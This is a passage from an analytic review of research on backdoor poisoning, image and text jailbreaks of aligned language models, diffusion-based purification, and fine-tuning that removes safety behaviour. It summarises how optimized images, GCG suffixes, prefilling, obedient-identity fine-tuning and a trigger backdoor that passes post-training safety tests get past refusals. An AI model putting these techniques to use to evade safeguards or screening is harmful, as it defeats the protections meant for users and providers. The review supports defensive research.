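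The defense's AUROC stayed above 99% against both Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch. Xie and colleagues then optimized a trigger to avoid activating the backdoor expert, and AUROC fell to 87.0%. This was a more direct test than the group had given confusion training. The new trigger was harder to detect but less effective, working only 73.5% of the time even without a defense, compared with 100% for ordinary BadNet.

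### Language-model training data

Some recent detectors for language-model data are post-hoc in Qi and colleagues' sense, because they rely on differences between poisoned and clean samples that arise without the defender's help. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) describes clustering the responses in the training data. Poisoned responses tend to resemble each other because they serve one malicious purpose, while clean ones vary. *GradSentry* (2026) examines the gradient that each sample produces during fine-tuning. The gradients of poisoned samples spread more evenly over many directions than those of clean samples, and the detector sets its threshold from the whole dataset.

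*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) takes a more proactive approach by rewriting the training data to neutralize poison. It argues for acting before training because nobody yet knows how to effectively remove a malicious backdoor once a language model has learned it. The formal argument for proactive defenses also covers rewriting, since the defender's choice of procedure includes how to process the data.

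Confusion training would also have difficulty with this kind of data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of samples needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows, so the poison rate can be far below 0.3%. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden among 10 million, a detector that found all of them and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean documents would discard about 1,200 clean documents for each poisoned one.

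Some attacks have no separate trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes attacks that change a model's behavior whenever a certain subject comes up. If a reserved set of clean text includes that subject, training on that text with wrong answers could erase the backdoor along with the normal behavior.

The distillation rounds may be a problem too. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a model fine-tuned only on a small set of poisoned examples may fail to learn the backdoor, yet learn it reliably when clean examples with the same task and format are mixed in. The clean examples help the model learn that the trigger is what matters. This held for both language models and an image classifier. Confusion training removes clean samples to concentrate the poison, so its later rounds could weaken the backdoor they are supposed to expose. A defender could check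 for this by comparing the samples flagged after one round with those flagged after six.

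## 2023: one image that jailbreaks aligned models

A backdoor attacker has to tamper with a model's training, but members of the Princeton group showed that an attacker can also make a finished language model misbehave through its input alone. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) used PGD to compute a single image that made an aligned model much more likely to comply with many kinds of harmful requests.

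They attacked vision-language models, in which an image encoder turns a picture into numbers and a connecting layer converts these into the format the language model uses for tokens (words or pieces of words). The main target, MiniGPT-4, adds an image encoder to Vicuna, an open-weight language model that learned from conversations with ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests. In MiniGPT-4, a picture takes up the space of 32 tokens.

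### From a wrong label to a harmful sentence

An attack on a classifier changes the image until a wrong label scores highest. A language model has no fixed list of labels. It gives a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Qi and colleagues therefore chose a small set of harmful sentences, y₁ to yₘ, and searched for the image that makes them most likely:

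minimize over x in B: Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | x)

Here B is the set of images the attacker may use. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a sentence probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The sentence then has a probability of 0.02 and a loss of 3.9. If a change to the image raises the three probabilities to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the sentence's probability rises to 0.09 and the loss falls to 2.4.

The rest of the attack is ordinary PGD. The gradient passes back through the language model and the image encoder to the pixels, and the attacker takes 5,000 steps of one brightness level each, using eight of the sentences at a time. In the constrained version, the attacker starts with a photograph of a panda and may change each pixel by at most 16, 32 or 64 of 255 levels. In the unconstrained version, the attacker starts with random noise and may use any pixel values, much as the attacker in the 2018 work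 could repaint a blank sign inside a mask. The image doesn't have to look innocent, because the person jailbreaking the model supplies it.

The set contained only 66 sentences, all hostile statements about one gender, one race or humanity as a whole. The researchers got them from an early LLaMA model that had no safety training. The loss includes no requests or answers to them. The attacker adds a request only when using the finished image.

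The researchers took this idea from prompt tuning, which adapts a language model to a task without changing its weights. The trainer optimizes an input placed before every question, and a few examples of the task can be enough. Qi and colleagues treated the 66 sentences as examples of a "jailbroken mode" and the image as the tuned input. If the comparison holds, the image should make the model more harmful in general, not just more likely to repeat those sentences.

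### Why pixels are easier to optimize than words

The gradient is accurate for small changes to a pixel, but less reliable for swapping one token for another, which is a large jump. A text attack therefore uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens and then has to run the model on each one.

Images also offer far more possibilities than text. Qi and colleagues calculated that there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible color images of 224 by 224 pixels. In MiniGPT-4, such an image takes up the same space as 32 tokens of text, which allow about 10¹²⁸ combinations from a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

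To compare text and image attacks, the researchers ran a text attack with the same loss and the same 66 sentences, using AutoPrompt, a published method for optimizing text, to choose 32 tokens freely. The text attack needed about 12 times as much computation as the image attack, yet its loss stayed higher than that of even the most tightly constrained image. The researchers cautioned that a better text optimizer might narrow the gap.

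### Results on MiniGPT-4

The researchers wrote 40 harmful requests in four categories, sampled ten answers to each and judged by hand whether the model had complied. The table shows the share of answers in which it did.

| Input sent with the request | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered panda | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
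| Altered panda, 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Altered panda, 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Altered panda, 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Unconstrained image | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimized text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The 66 sentences contained no disinformation or instructions for crimes, so the increases in those two categories are the best evidence that the image does more than make the model repeat those sentences. The increases fit the prompt-tuning explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out others.

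With an ordinary picture of a panda, MiniGPT-4 already complied about half the time in two of the four categories. Across all 400 answers, the unconstrained image raised compliance from about 40% to about 82%, so the attack weakened safeguards that were already unreliable. Judging by the percentages, the categories contained 13, 9, 15 and 3 requests, so the variation in the last column means little.

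The text attack was weaker than the best image in every category. It cut compliance with requests about violence and crime to less than half the baseline, so fitting the 66 sentences evidently doesn't guarantee a jailbreak.

Larger automated tests had similar results. The researchers used the 1,225 hardest prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity, flagged 34.8% of MiniGPT-4's continuations with the unaltered panda and 67.2% with the 64/255 version. With optimized text, the rate was 54.8%, slightly more than the 53.6% for the 16/255 image. On 1,000 other prompts, written by people trying to provoke harmful answers, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 9.4% of responses with the unaltered panda and between 20.7% and 24.7% with the adversarial images.

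The attack also worked on a better-defended model, the researchers' version of LLaVA, which used LLaMA-2-Chat. Meta had trained LLaMA-2-Chat on example conversations and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. The attack raised the LLaVA model's toxicity rate from 9.2% to 52.3%. This result partly addresses the concern about MiniGPT-4's baselines, but it measures toxic continuations, and the researchers tried the hand-judged requests only on MiniGPT-4.

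### Two other papers that summer

Two other teams published attacks on aligned models shortly after the first version of the Princeton paper. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) also ran PGD on images. Their loss function targeted the start of the response, because a model that begins with harmful text tends to continue that way. The attack succeeded every time on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, usually with small changes to a random starting image. But they counted any output containing the chosen toxic phrase as a success, and they did not look for a single image that would work with many requests.

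Carlini and colleagues were more interested in whether a failed attack shows that a model is safe. Two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, made Vicuna produce the chosen toxic text in at most 8% of trials. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the team built test cases with known solutions. They searched by brute force for text that made GPT-2, an older language model, produce an unlikely next token, then tested whether each attack could find any text with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The attacks were too weak for their failure to show that any model was safe, and the team conjectured that a better attack would break aligned models through text alone.

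Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, soon produced one. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens to the end of a request and optimizes it so that the model starts its answer by agreeing to help. GCG closely resembles AutoPrompt, except that at each step it tries replacements across all positions in the string rather than at just one. With the same number of trials per step, GCG got Vicuna to output an exact harmful string in 88 of 100 cases, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt.

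The Princeton text attack used AutoPrompt as its optimizer, and that choice probably explains part of the gap between the image and text attacks in that experiment. Qi and colleagues were right to be cautious about the gap.

GCG's strings also worked on commercial models whose weights the attackers didn't have. They succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% of the time on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% of the time on Anthropic's Claude.

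### Does the image work on other models?

Qi and colleagues also tested whether an image made for one model would work on another. For each pair of models, the table shows the share of continuations that Perspective API flagged for the best of four images.

| Image made for | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2% | 57.5% | 17.9% |
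| InstructBLIP | 52.4% | 61.3% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA | 44.8% | 46.5% | 52.3% |

Choosing the best image makes transfer look more dependable than it was. The paper's appendix gives all 24 combinations of image and new target, and in 7 of them toxicity fell below the target's baseline. All seven involved LLaVA as either source or target. The eight transfers between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which both use Vicuna, all raised toxicity. An attacker could get the figures in the table by trying several images on the target, but an image picked in advance might not raise toxicity at all.

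In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues ran a much larger test on more than 40 open models. They optimized each image to produce answers that were both harmful and useful to the person asking, and had Claude 3 Opus score the results. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training. Almost none worked on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. An image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still failed on the rest.

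The images transferred only between models that were nearly identical. When models started from the same weights and differed only in additional training data, an image made for one raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original target. The effect faded as a model trained for longer. It disappeared when developers had first trained the connecting layer separately, which suggests that this layer matters a great deal. However, when the researchers optimized an image against eight models very similar to the target, they could jailbreak most targets almost as well as by attacking them directly.

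Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may give the optimizer too many options. Their images had about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values, so the optimizer can probably find patterns that exploit each attacked model separately and don't work on any other. Attacking eight models took no more steps than attacking one, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, the large number of possible images makes attacks easy to optimize but also makes them transfer badly.

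The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the Princeton images made new models more toxic but weren't shown to jailbreak them fully. A model can write more toxic continuations and still refuse to give useful help with a crime. They also used a different loss, so they didn't test the Princeton images themselves, and they don't claim that transfer is impossible. But their study covered far more models and used a measure closer to real misuse. On this evidence, an attacker needs the weights of the target or of a closely related model. A company that lightly fine-tunes an open model and offers it to the public is therefore more exposed than one that keeps its model private.

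Attackers can target private models with readable text instead. In *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024) hide part of a harmful request as words inside a generated illustration and show that this can jailbreak GPT-4o. Like the signs in *CHAI*, the attack relies on the model reading the image correctly, and it needs no gradient. They also find that crude versions of such images are easy to detect, because the part containing the text differs measurably in complexity from the rest.

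These results don't give a success rate for the multimodal models of 2025 and 2026. Every open-weight model in the 2024 study failed when the attacker had its weights, so newer ones are probably vulnerable too, unless their developers have trained them to resist optimized images. Optimized images transfer poorly to other models, which is mildly reassuring for newer private models, but this isn't evidence about attacks that use readable text.

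### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

Qi and colleagues thought the defenses developed for classifiers were unlikely to help. Adversarial training and certified defenses (they cited the group's own PatchCleanser) required too much computation for models of this size. Most of these defenses also assume a fixed list of labels, and many assume small changes to the image, though a jailbreaker has no reason to keep the changes small.

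They tested DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues had introduced in 2022. It mixes random noise into the image to drown out the adversarial pattern, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and restore a natural-looking picture. The noisy image is

xₜ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η

where x is the original image and η is random noise. The researchers tried three noise levels, with √(1 − α) equal to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and used Stable Diffusion to restore the image. The table shows the share of MiniGPT-4's continuations that Perspective API flagged. The baseline is 34.8%.

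| Adversarial image | No cleaning | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| Unconstrained | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

Qi and colleagues concluded that all three levels worked, but only the middle one brought every image within three points of the baseline. The image with the smallest changes weakened least, keeping most of its effect at the other two levels.

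A bigger limitation is that they computed all four images without taking DiffPure into account. They acknowledged that an adaptive attack might defeat it, but didn't try one. They also noted that DiffPure protects only models that a company runs itself, because an attacker with a private copy of the model can leave out the cleaning step.

Other researchers ran adaptive attacks on DiffPure, mostly with image classifiers. This is difficult because DiffPure runs its diffusion model many times on each image, and computing an exact gradient through all those runs takes a lot of memory. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure's inventors had used an approximate gradient and reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) imitated the cleaning with fewer, larger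 steps so that they could compute a gradient through the whole process, and they averaged that gradient over 20 random runs. Their PGD attack left a robust accuracy of 74.38% with the inventors' type of gradient and 46.84% with the new one.

The later *DiffAttack* (2023) reports cutting robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20% compared with earlier attacks on this kind of defense. *ADBM* (2024) argues that even the improved tests were insufficient, partly because Lee and Kim's shortcut doesn't give the full gradient. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a small experiment that started from 64 correctly classified images and ran PGD through an entire diffusion defense for 100 steps. The run took two days on two graphics cards and left an estimated worst-case accuracy of 14.1%.

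DiffPure also adds different noise each time, so the same image may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) both criticize tests that clean each image only once. If an image gets past the cleaning 10% of the time, someone who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. This matters especially for jailbreaks, since a user can usually resend a request and needs only one attempt to work.

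The strongest evidence for such defenses comes from Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*. Their method, DiffCAP, adds noise only until the image encoder's output stops changing much, then removes it. Under an adaptive attack with a budget of 8/255, LLaVA's score for describing photographs fell only from 122.2 to 114.9. But the attack used a simple stand-in for the gradient of the cleaning step. Lee and Kim had found that this kind of attack badly overstates the strength of DiffPure, which scored 81.45% under it but 46.84% under their own attack. DiffCAP may therefore also be weaker than it looks. Even without an attack, it lowered LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in images from 36.9% to 25.1%, probably because the cleaning blurs small letters.

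None of these attacks targeted the Princeton setup, where an attacker would have to compute gradients through both Stable Diffusion and a 13-billion-parameter language model. That would take a lot of computation, but the results on classifiers make it likely that DiffPure would protect MiniGPT-4 much less well against an attacker who planned for it.

### What came from the earlier image research

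The clearest link to the earlier research is the people involved. Qi and Mittal had just worked together on confusion training. The paper thanks Tong Wu and Chong Xiang, who had built patch defenses, for their help and discussions. But Kaixuan Huang, who shared first authorship with Qi, had not worked on confusion training.

The reuse of PGD is weaker evidence, because Carlini and colleagues independently applied it to the same kind of model at almost the same time.

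The paper's abstract says the findings link the long-studied weaknesses of neural networks to AI alignment, and its conclusion raises the question of how alignment can succeed in a hostile environment while adversarial examples remain unsolved. These passages are better evidence of the connection than Qi's later research summary because they date from the work itself. But Carlini and colleagues also presented their paper as a way to unite the two fields, so the idea wasn't particular to Princeton either.

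Adaptive evaluation carried over only partly. The researchers named the weakness in their DiffPure test but didn't build the attack that could expose it, although Song and Mittal had built such attacks against privacy defenses. The paper's most distinctive result is that one image made from 66 narrow sentences weakens a model's refusals in general. That result owes more to prompt tuning, a method from language model research, than to the earlier adversarial work.

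## 2023 to 2025: fine-tuning and the shallowness of safety training

The Princeton jailbreak image left the language model's weights unchanged, but developers often let customers change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on their own examples. Meta's guide to its open-weight Llama 2 models recommends fine-tuning, and in August 2023 OpenAI began letting customers submit data to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights it keeps private.

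*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's refusals survive fine-tuning. Its co-authors included Xie and Mittal, as well as Yi Zeng and Ruoxi Jia of Virginia Tech, who had worked on *ASSET*, the paper that exposed weaknesses in the Princeton group's confusion training.

### Three levels of risk

The researchers collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, meaning full compliance. When the researchers reduced the scores to "harmful" or "not harmful", GPT-4 agreed well with human judges (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

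The table shows the harmfulness rate before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | Examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and answers | 10 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Harmful requests and answers | 100 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| A new, obedient identity | 10 | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | about 50,000 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
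| Dolly (everyday instructions) | about 14,600 | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 80,000 | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples removed most of its refusals and cost less than $0.20. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the model had learned to comply with harmful requests in general. After training on 100 harmful examples, it kept most of its general ability, scoring 7.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.00 before.

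A provider can try to block such data, so the researchers also wrote ten examples with no harmful content. These taught the model a new identity that puts obedience first, and they worked almost as well on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The last three rows involve no attacker. The researchers used popular training sets, removing the safety-related examples from Alpaca and Dolly to imitate a customer who takes no precautions. The damage was smaller but consistent, and it depended on the training settings. Llama's rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca ranged from 15.8% to 46.4%. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning seemed the most affected.

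### Screening the training data

OpenAI already screened customers' training data in 2023, but its system blocked none of the 100 harmful examples. Three general moderation tools flagged at most 17% of the requests and 27% of the answers. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when the researchers used it as a judge, so better screening was possible. But neither GPT-4 nor the other tools flagged any of the ten identity examples. The researchers reported their results to OpenAI before publication, so its safeguards may have changed since.

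A provider can also mix refusals into the customer's data. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, and adding ten to the identity examples cut it from 87.3% to 13.0%. With Alpaca, 500 refusals cut the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did not lower it further. In every case the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning.

Screening was still the main safeguard two years later. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), providers run classifiers on the training data and reject datasets with too much flagged content. Attackers have evaded this by, among other methods, encoding harmful text so that each example looks innocent. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) argues that checking examples one at a time has basic limits, though it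 does not present its own attack as the most practical one. Harmless data that happens to weaken safety is even harder to screen because it contains nothing for a content filter to flag.

### A backdoor that passes the safety test

A provider could instead test each model after fine-tuning and withhold any that fails. To show how an attacker might get past such a test, the researchers planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned it on 100 harmful requests containing a trigger phrase, paired with harmful answers, and 100 harmful requests without the phrase, paired with refusals. The resulting model had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on the ordinary test, close to the original model's 1.8%. When the trigger was added to the same requests, the rate was 63.3%.

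The refusals help hide the attack. A provider that routinely mixes in refusals might therefore make a backdoored model look safer without removing the backdoor.

This attacker has far more control over the data than someone who poisons an image classifier. In the group's main 2022 tests, the poisoner contributed less than 1% of the images, and the victim was the company that trained on them. Here the attacker supplies the whole dataset, with the trigger in half of it, and the provider trains an already aligned model on it. The victim is whoever relies on the safety test, such as the provider or someone who later downloads the model. The trigger also makes the model comply with many kinds of harmful request, which is a broader effect than forcing one label.

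But unlike the image poisoner, the attacker also has to get past screening for harmful content. The 100 triggered examples were openly harmful, and GPT-4 had flagged all of the originals. Good screening before training would therefore probably stop this backdoor, even though it evades testing after training.

### Measuring the difference token by token

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed that ten examples can undo so much safety training because that training mostly changes how an answer begins. They call this shallow safety alignment.

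The researchers compared two aligned models, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with their base models, the versions from before alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers forced the base models to start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", Llama's harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% and Gemma's from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to teach them to start one.

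To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, the researchers had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 requests. They fed each answer to the aligned and base models one token at a time and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed:

D(k) = Σᵥ p_aligned(v) · log [ p_aligned(v) / p_base(v) ]

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The sum covers every possible token v, and both probabilities depend on the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer.

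Suppose an answer can begin only with "I", which leads to a refusal, or "Sure". If the aligned model gives these words probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 and the base model gives them 0.20 and 0.80, the divergence between the models is 1.48. If, thirty tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and the base model gives each 0.50, the divergence is only 0.005. In both model families, the measured divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

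The researchers suggested that ordinary alignment methods do little to teach a model more than how to begin a refusal. People who write example answers don't write refusals that start halfway through harmful instructions. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, training rarely penalizes what the model would have written after a harmful beginning.

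### What shallowness explains

If safety depends on the opening, any method that changes the opening should bypass it. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first few tokens of the answer and lets the model continue. This is possible with open weights and some commercial services. Prefilling five harmful tokens made Llama-2-7B-Chat comply 42.1% of the time, and prefilling 40 raised this to 57.0%. GCG, which optimizes for an agreeable opening, has a similar effect. Even repeated random sampling can eventually produce an answer that doesn't start with a refusal.

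Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the first tokens most. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The explanation for why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety is more tentative. Aligned models tend to open helpful answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help", but many datasets start directly with the answer. Training therefore makes large corrections to the opening tokens, which may also disturb the refusals. This fits the timing on a dataset of dialogue summaries, where the harmfulness rate reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600.

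The group's own jailbreak image fits the theory less neatly, because its inventors had not optimized it for an agreeable opening.

### Two remedies

One remedy trains the model to recover from a bad start. Each safety recovery example contains a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The researchers minimized

0.2 · average[ −log p(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens) ] + 0.8 · average[ −log p(usual answer | harmless request) ]

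For "Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" (2024), the researchers couldn't repeat Meta's alignment process, so they fine-tuned the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat using 256 harmful requests. They trained the model to refuse even when the first k tokens of a harmful answer were already in place. Half the time k was zero, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. A second term in the training objective kept the model's answers to harmless requests the same.

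| Attack | Success on original model | Success on retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, the group's requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, its inventors' requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, the group's requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, its inventors' requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model lost little usefulness. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model in 49.5% of comparisons, down from 51.8%. Its safety also held up much better after harmless fine-tuning, but training on 100 harmful examples still raised its harmfulness rate to 55.2%.

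The other remedy changes how fine-tuning works. It multiplies the usual gradient for each token by

w = 2σ( β · log[ p_aligned / p_tuned ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the two probabilities are those that the original and fine-tuned models give the training token. Suppose fine-tuning has raised the probability of a token from 0.01 to 0.10. With β = 2, w falls to about 0.02, so training almost stops pushing that token further. With β = 0.1, w is still 0.89. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, which protects the opening and leaves the remainder fairly free.

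They also used a warm-up, which starts with very small training steps and makes them larger over the first ten. The table shows Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness rate with and without each measure.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary training | Ordinary, with warm-up | Constrained, with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 4.6% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 44.8% | 8.1% |
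| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.5% | 10.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Math problems | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

The constraint provided most of the protection against attacks. On harmless data, the warm-up alone worked nearly as well, so a careful customer might avoid most of the damage without the new method. The constraint lowered accuracy on math problems from 41.7% to 37.4%.

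Protecting the opening in particular was important. The harmful examples still produced a rate of 86.2% when every token had the weak setting. Using the strong setting throughout lowered the rate to 0.5%, but the model could no longer learn the math task and solved only 2.1% of the problems. These results are some of the best evidence for the theory.

The constraint works only if the provider controls the training, because anyone with the weights can train without it. The group later faced this harder problem when it tested tamper-resistant safeguards. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an earlier attack that can work even when the provider controls the training. It trains a model to refuse first and then comply, which gets past defenses that act only on the first tokens.

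### One cause for many failures

The search for a single cause resembles the group's 2022 attack on latent separability, which *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) also identifies as an assumption behind a line of defenses. In both projects, the researchers found something that many methods relied on, changed it, and measured the effect on several of those methods.

The newer claim is harder to prove. One working backdoor without a clear cluster is enough to show that latent separability can fail. To show that shallowness causes jailbreaks, the researchers had to deepen the alignment and change nothing else. But the retraining also included extra examples of ordinary refusals, so depth wasn't the only change. GCG also still succeeded about half as often as before on the group's own requests, which suggests that shallowness is only part of the explanation.

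The evaluation of the remedies was also less adaptive than the 2022 attack. Qi and colleagues optimized new GCG strings against the retrained model, but they still optimized for an agreeable opening, which no longer guaranteed a harmful answer. An attacker who knew about the recovery training would choose a different goal. The researchers acknowledged that future adaptive attacks might defeat both remedies.

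### Looking for safety in the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues, again including Qi, Xie and Mittal, looked for the fragility in the model's weights instead of its answers. They estimated how much each weight in Llama-2-Chat mattered for refusals and for ordinary tasks, then picked out the weights that mattered only for refusals.

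Removing less than 3% of the weights raised attack success from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests, originally 58%, stayed above 50%. The team got a similar result by removing about 2.5% of the ranks, the independent directions in which a layer can change its output. When the team removed the weights that mattered most for refusals without sparing those needed for ordinary tasks, accuracy fell to about 35%.

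Freezing the few weights that carry the refusals barely protected the model when it was fine-tuned on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. The attack success rate afterward was 94% with nothing frozen and 89% with the top two thirds of the safety weights frozen. Freezing helped more with only ten examples, cutting the rate from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old safety mechanism.

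Later studies give reason to doubt that safety depends on a fixed set of weights. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that helpful and harmful fine-tuning change the weights along largely the same directions. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) tested whether different datasets identify the same safety region, and concluded that a consistently identifiable region is unlikely to exist. These results are compatible with the pruning experiment, because removing one small set of weights can disable refusals even if another dataset would have picked out a different set. But they make it less likely that a defender can preserve safety by protecting one part of the model.

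### Disagreement about shallowness

Other teams confirmed that fine-tuning removes refusals. Xianjun Yang and colleagues published a similar attack on aligned models the same month as the Princeton paper, and Qiusi Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's protections a month later. The cause is less settled, especially when the fine-tuning data is harmless, and several of the proposed explanations could be true at once. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) attributes the damage to an overlap between the directions that improve usefulness and those that affect safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other explanations, including similarity between the fine-tuning and alignment data.

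In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) accept that alignment is shallow but argue that depth is not the whole problem. Language models tend to continue whatever they have started. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest with fairly high confidence, so the later tokens produce only small gradients and training changes little there. The researchers prove this for an idealized model that becomes almost certain of each next token. In real Llama models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but only to around 0.5, so the proof describes a tendency in these models rather than their exact behavior.

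The same tendency can work against a refusal the model has already begun. Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage partway through a long refusal could make the rest of the answer harmful. They therefore propose a version of adversarial training that repeatedly finds the insertion most likely to keep the model producing harmful text, then trains the model to return to refusing. This has the same nested structure as the method Madry and colleagues used for images, with partial answers in place of altered pixels.

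The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes more cautiously that studies of selected models and settings are compatible with shallow alignment but don't show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top of an unchanged model.

Newer training methods also suggest that shallowness is avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that orders training in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, it suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, averaged over three models. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before deciding, and the effect of training spreads across that assessment instead of concentrating in the first few tokens.

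### Models of 2025 and 2026

The Princeton experiments used small open models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but later models had the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled answers with up to thousands of harmful tokens. Prefilling 25 tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25% at 100 tokens.

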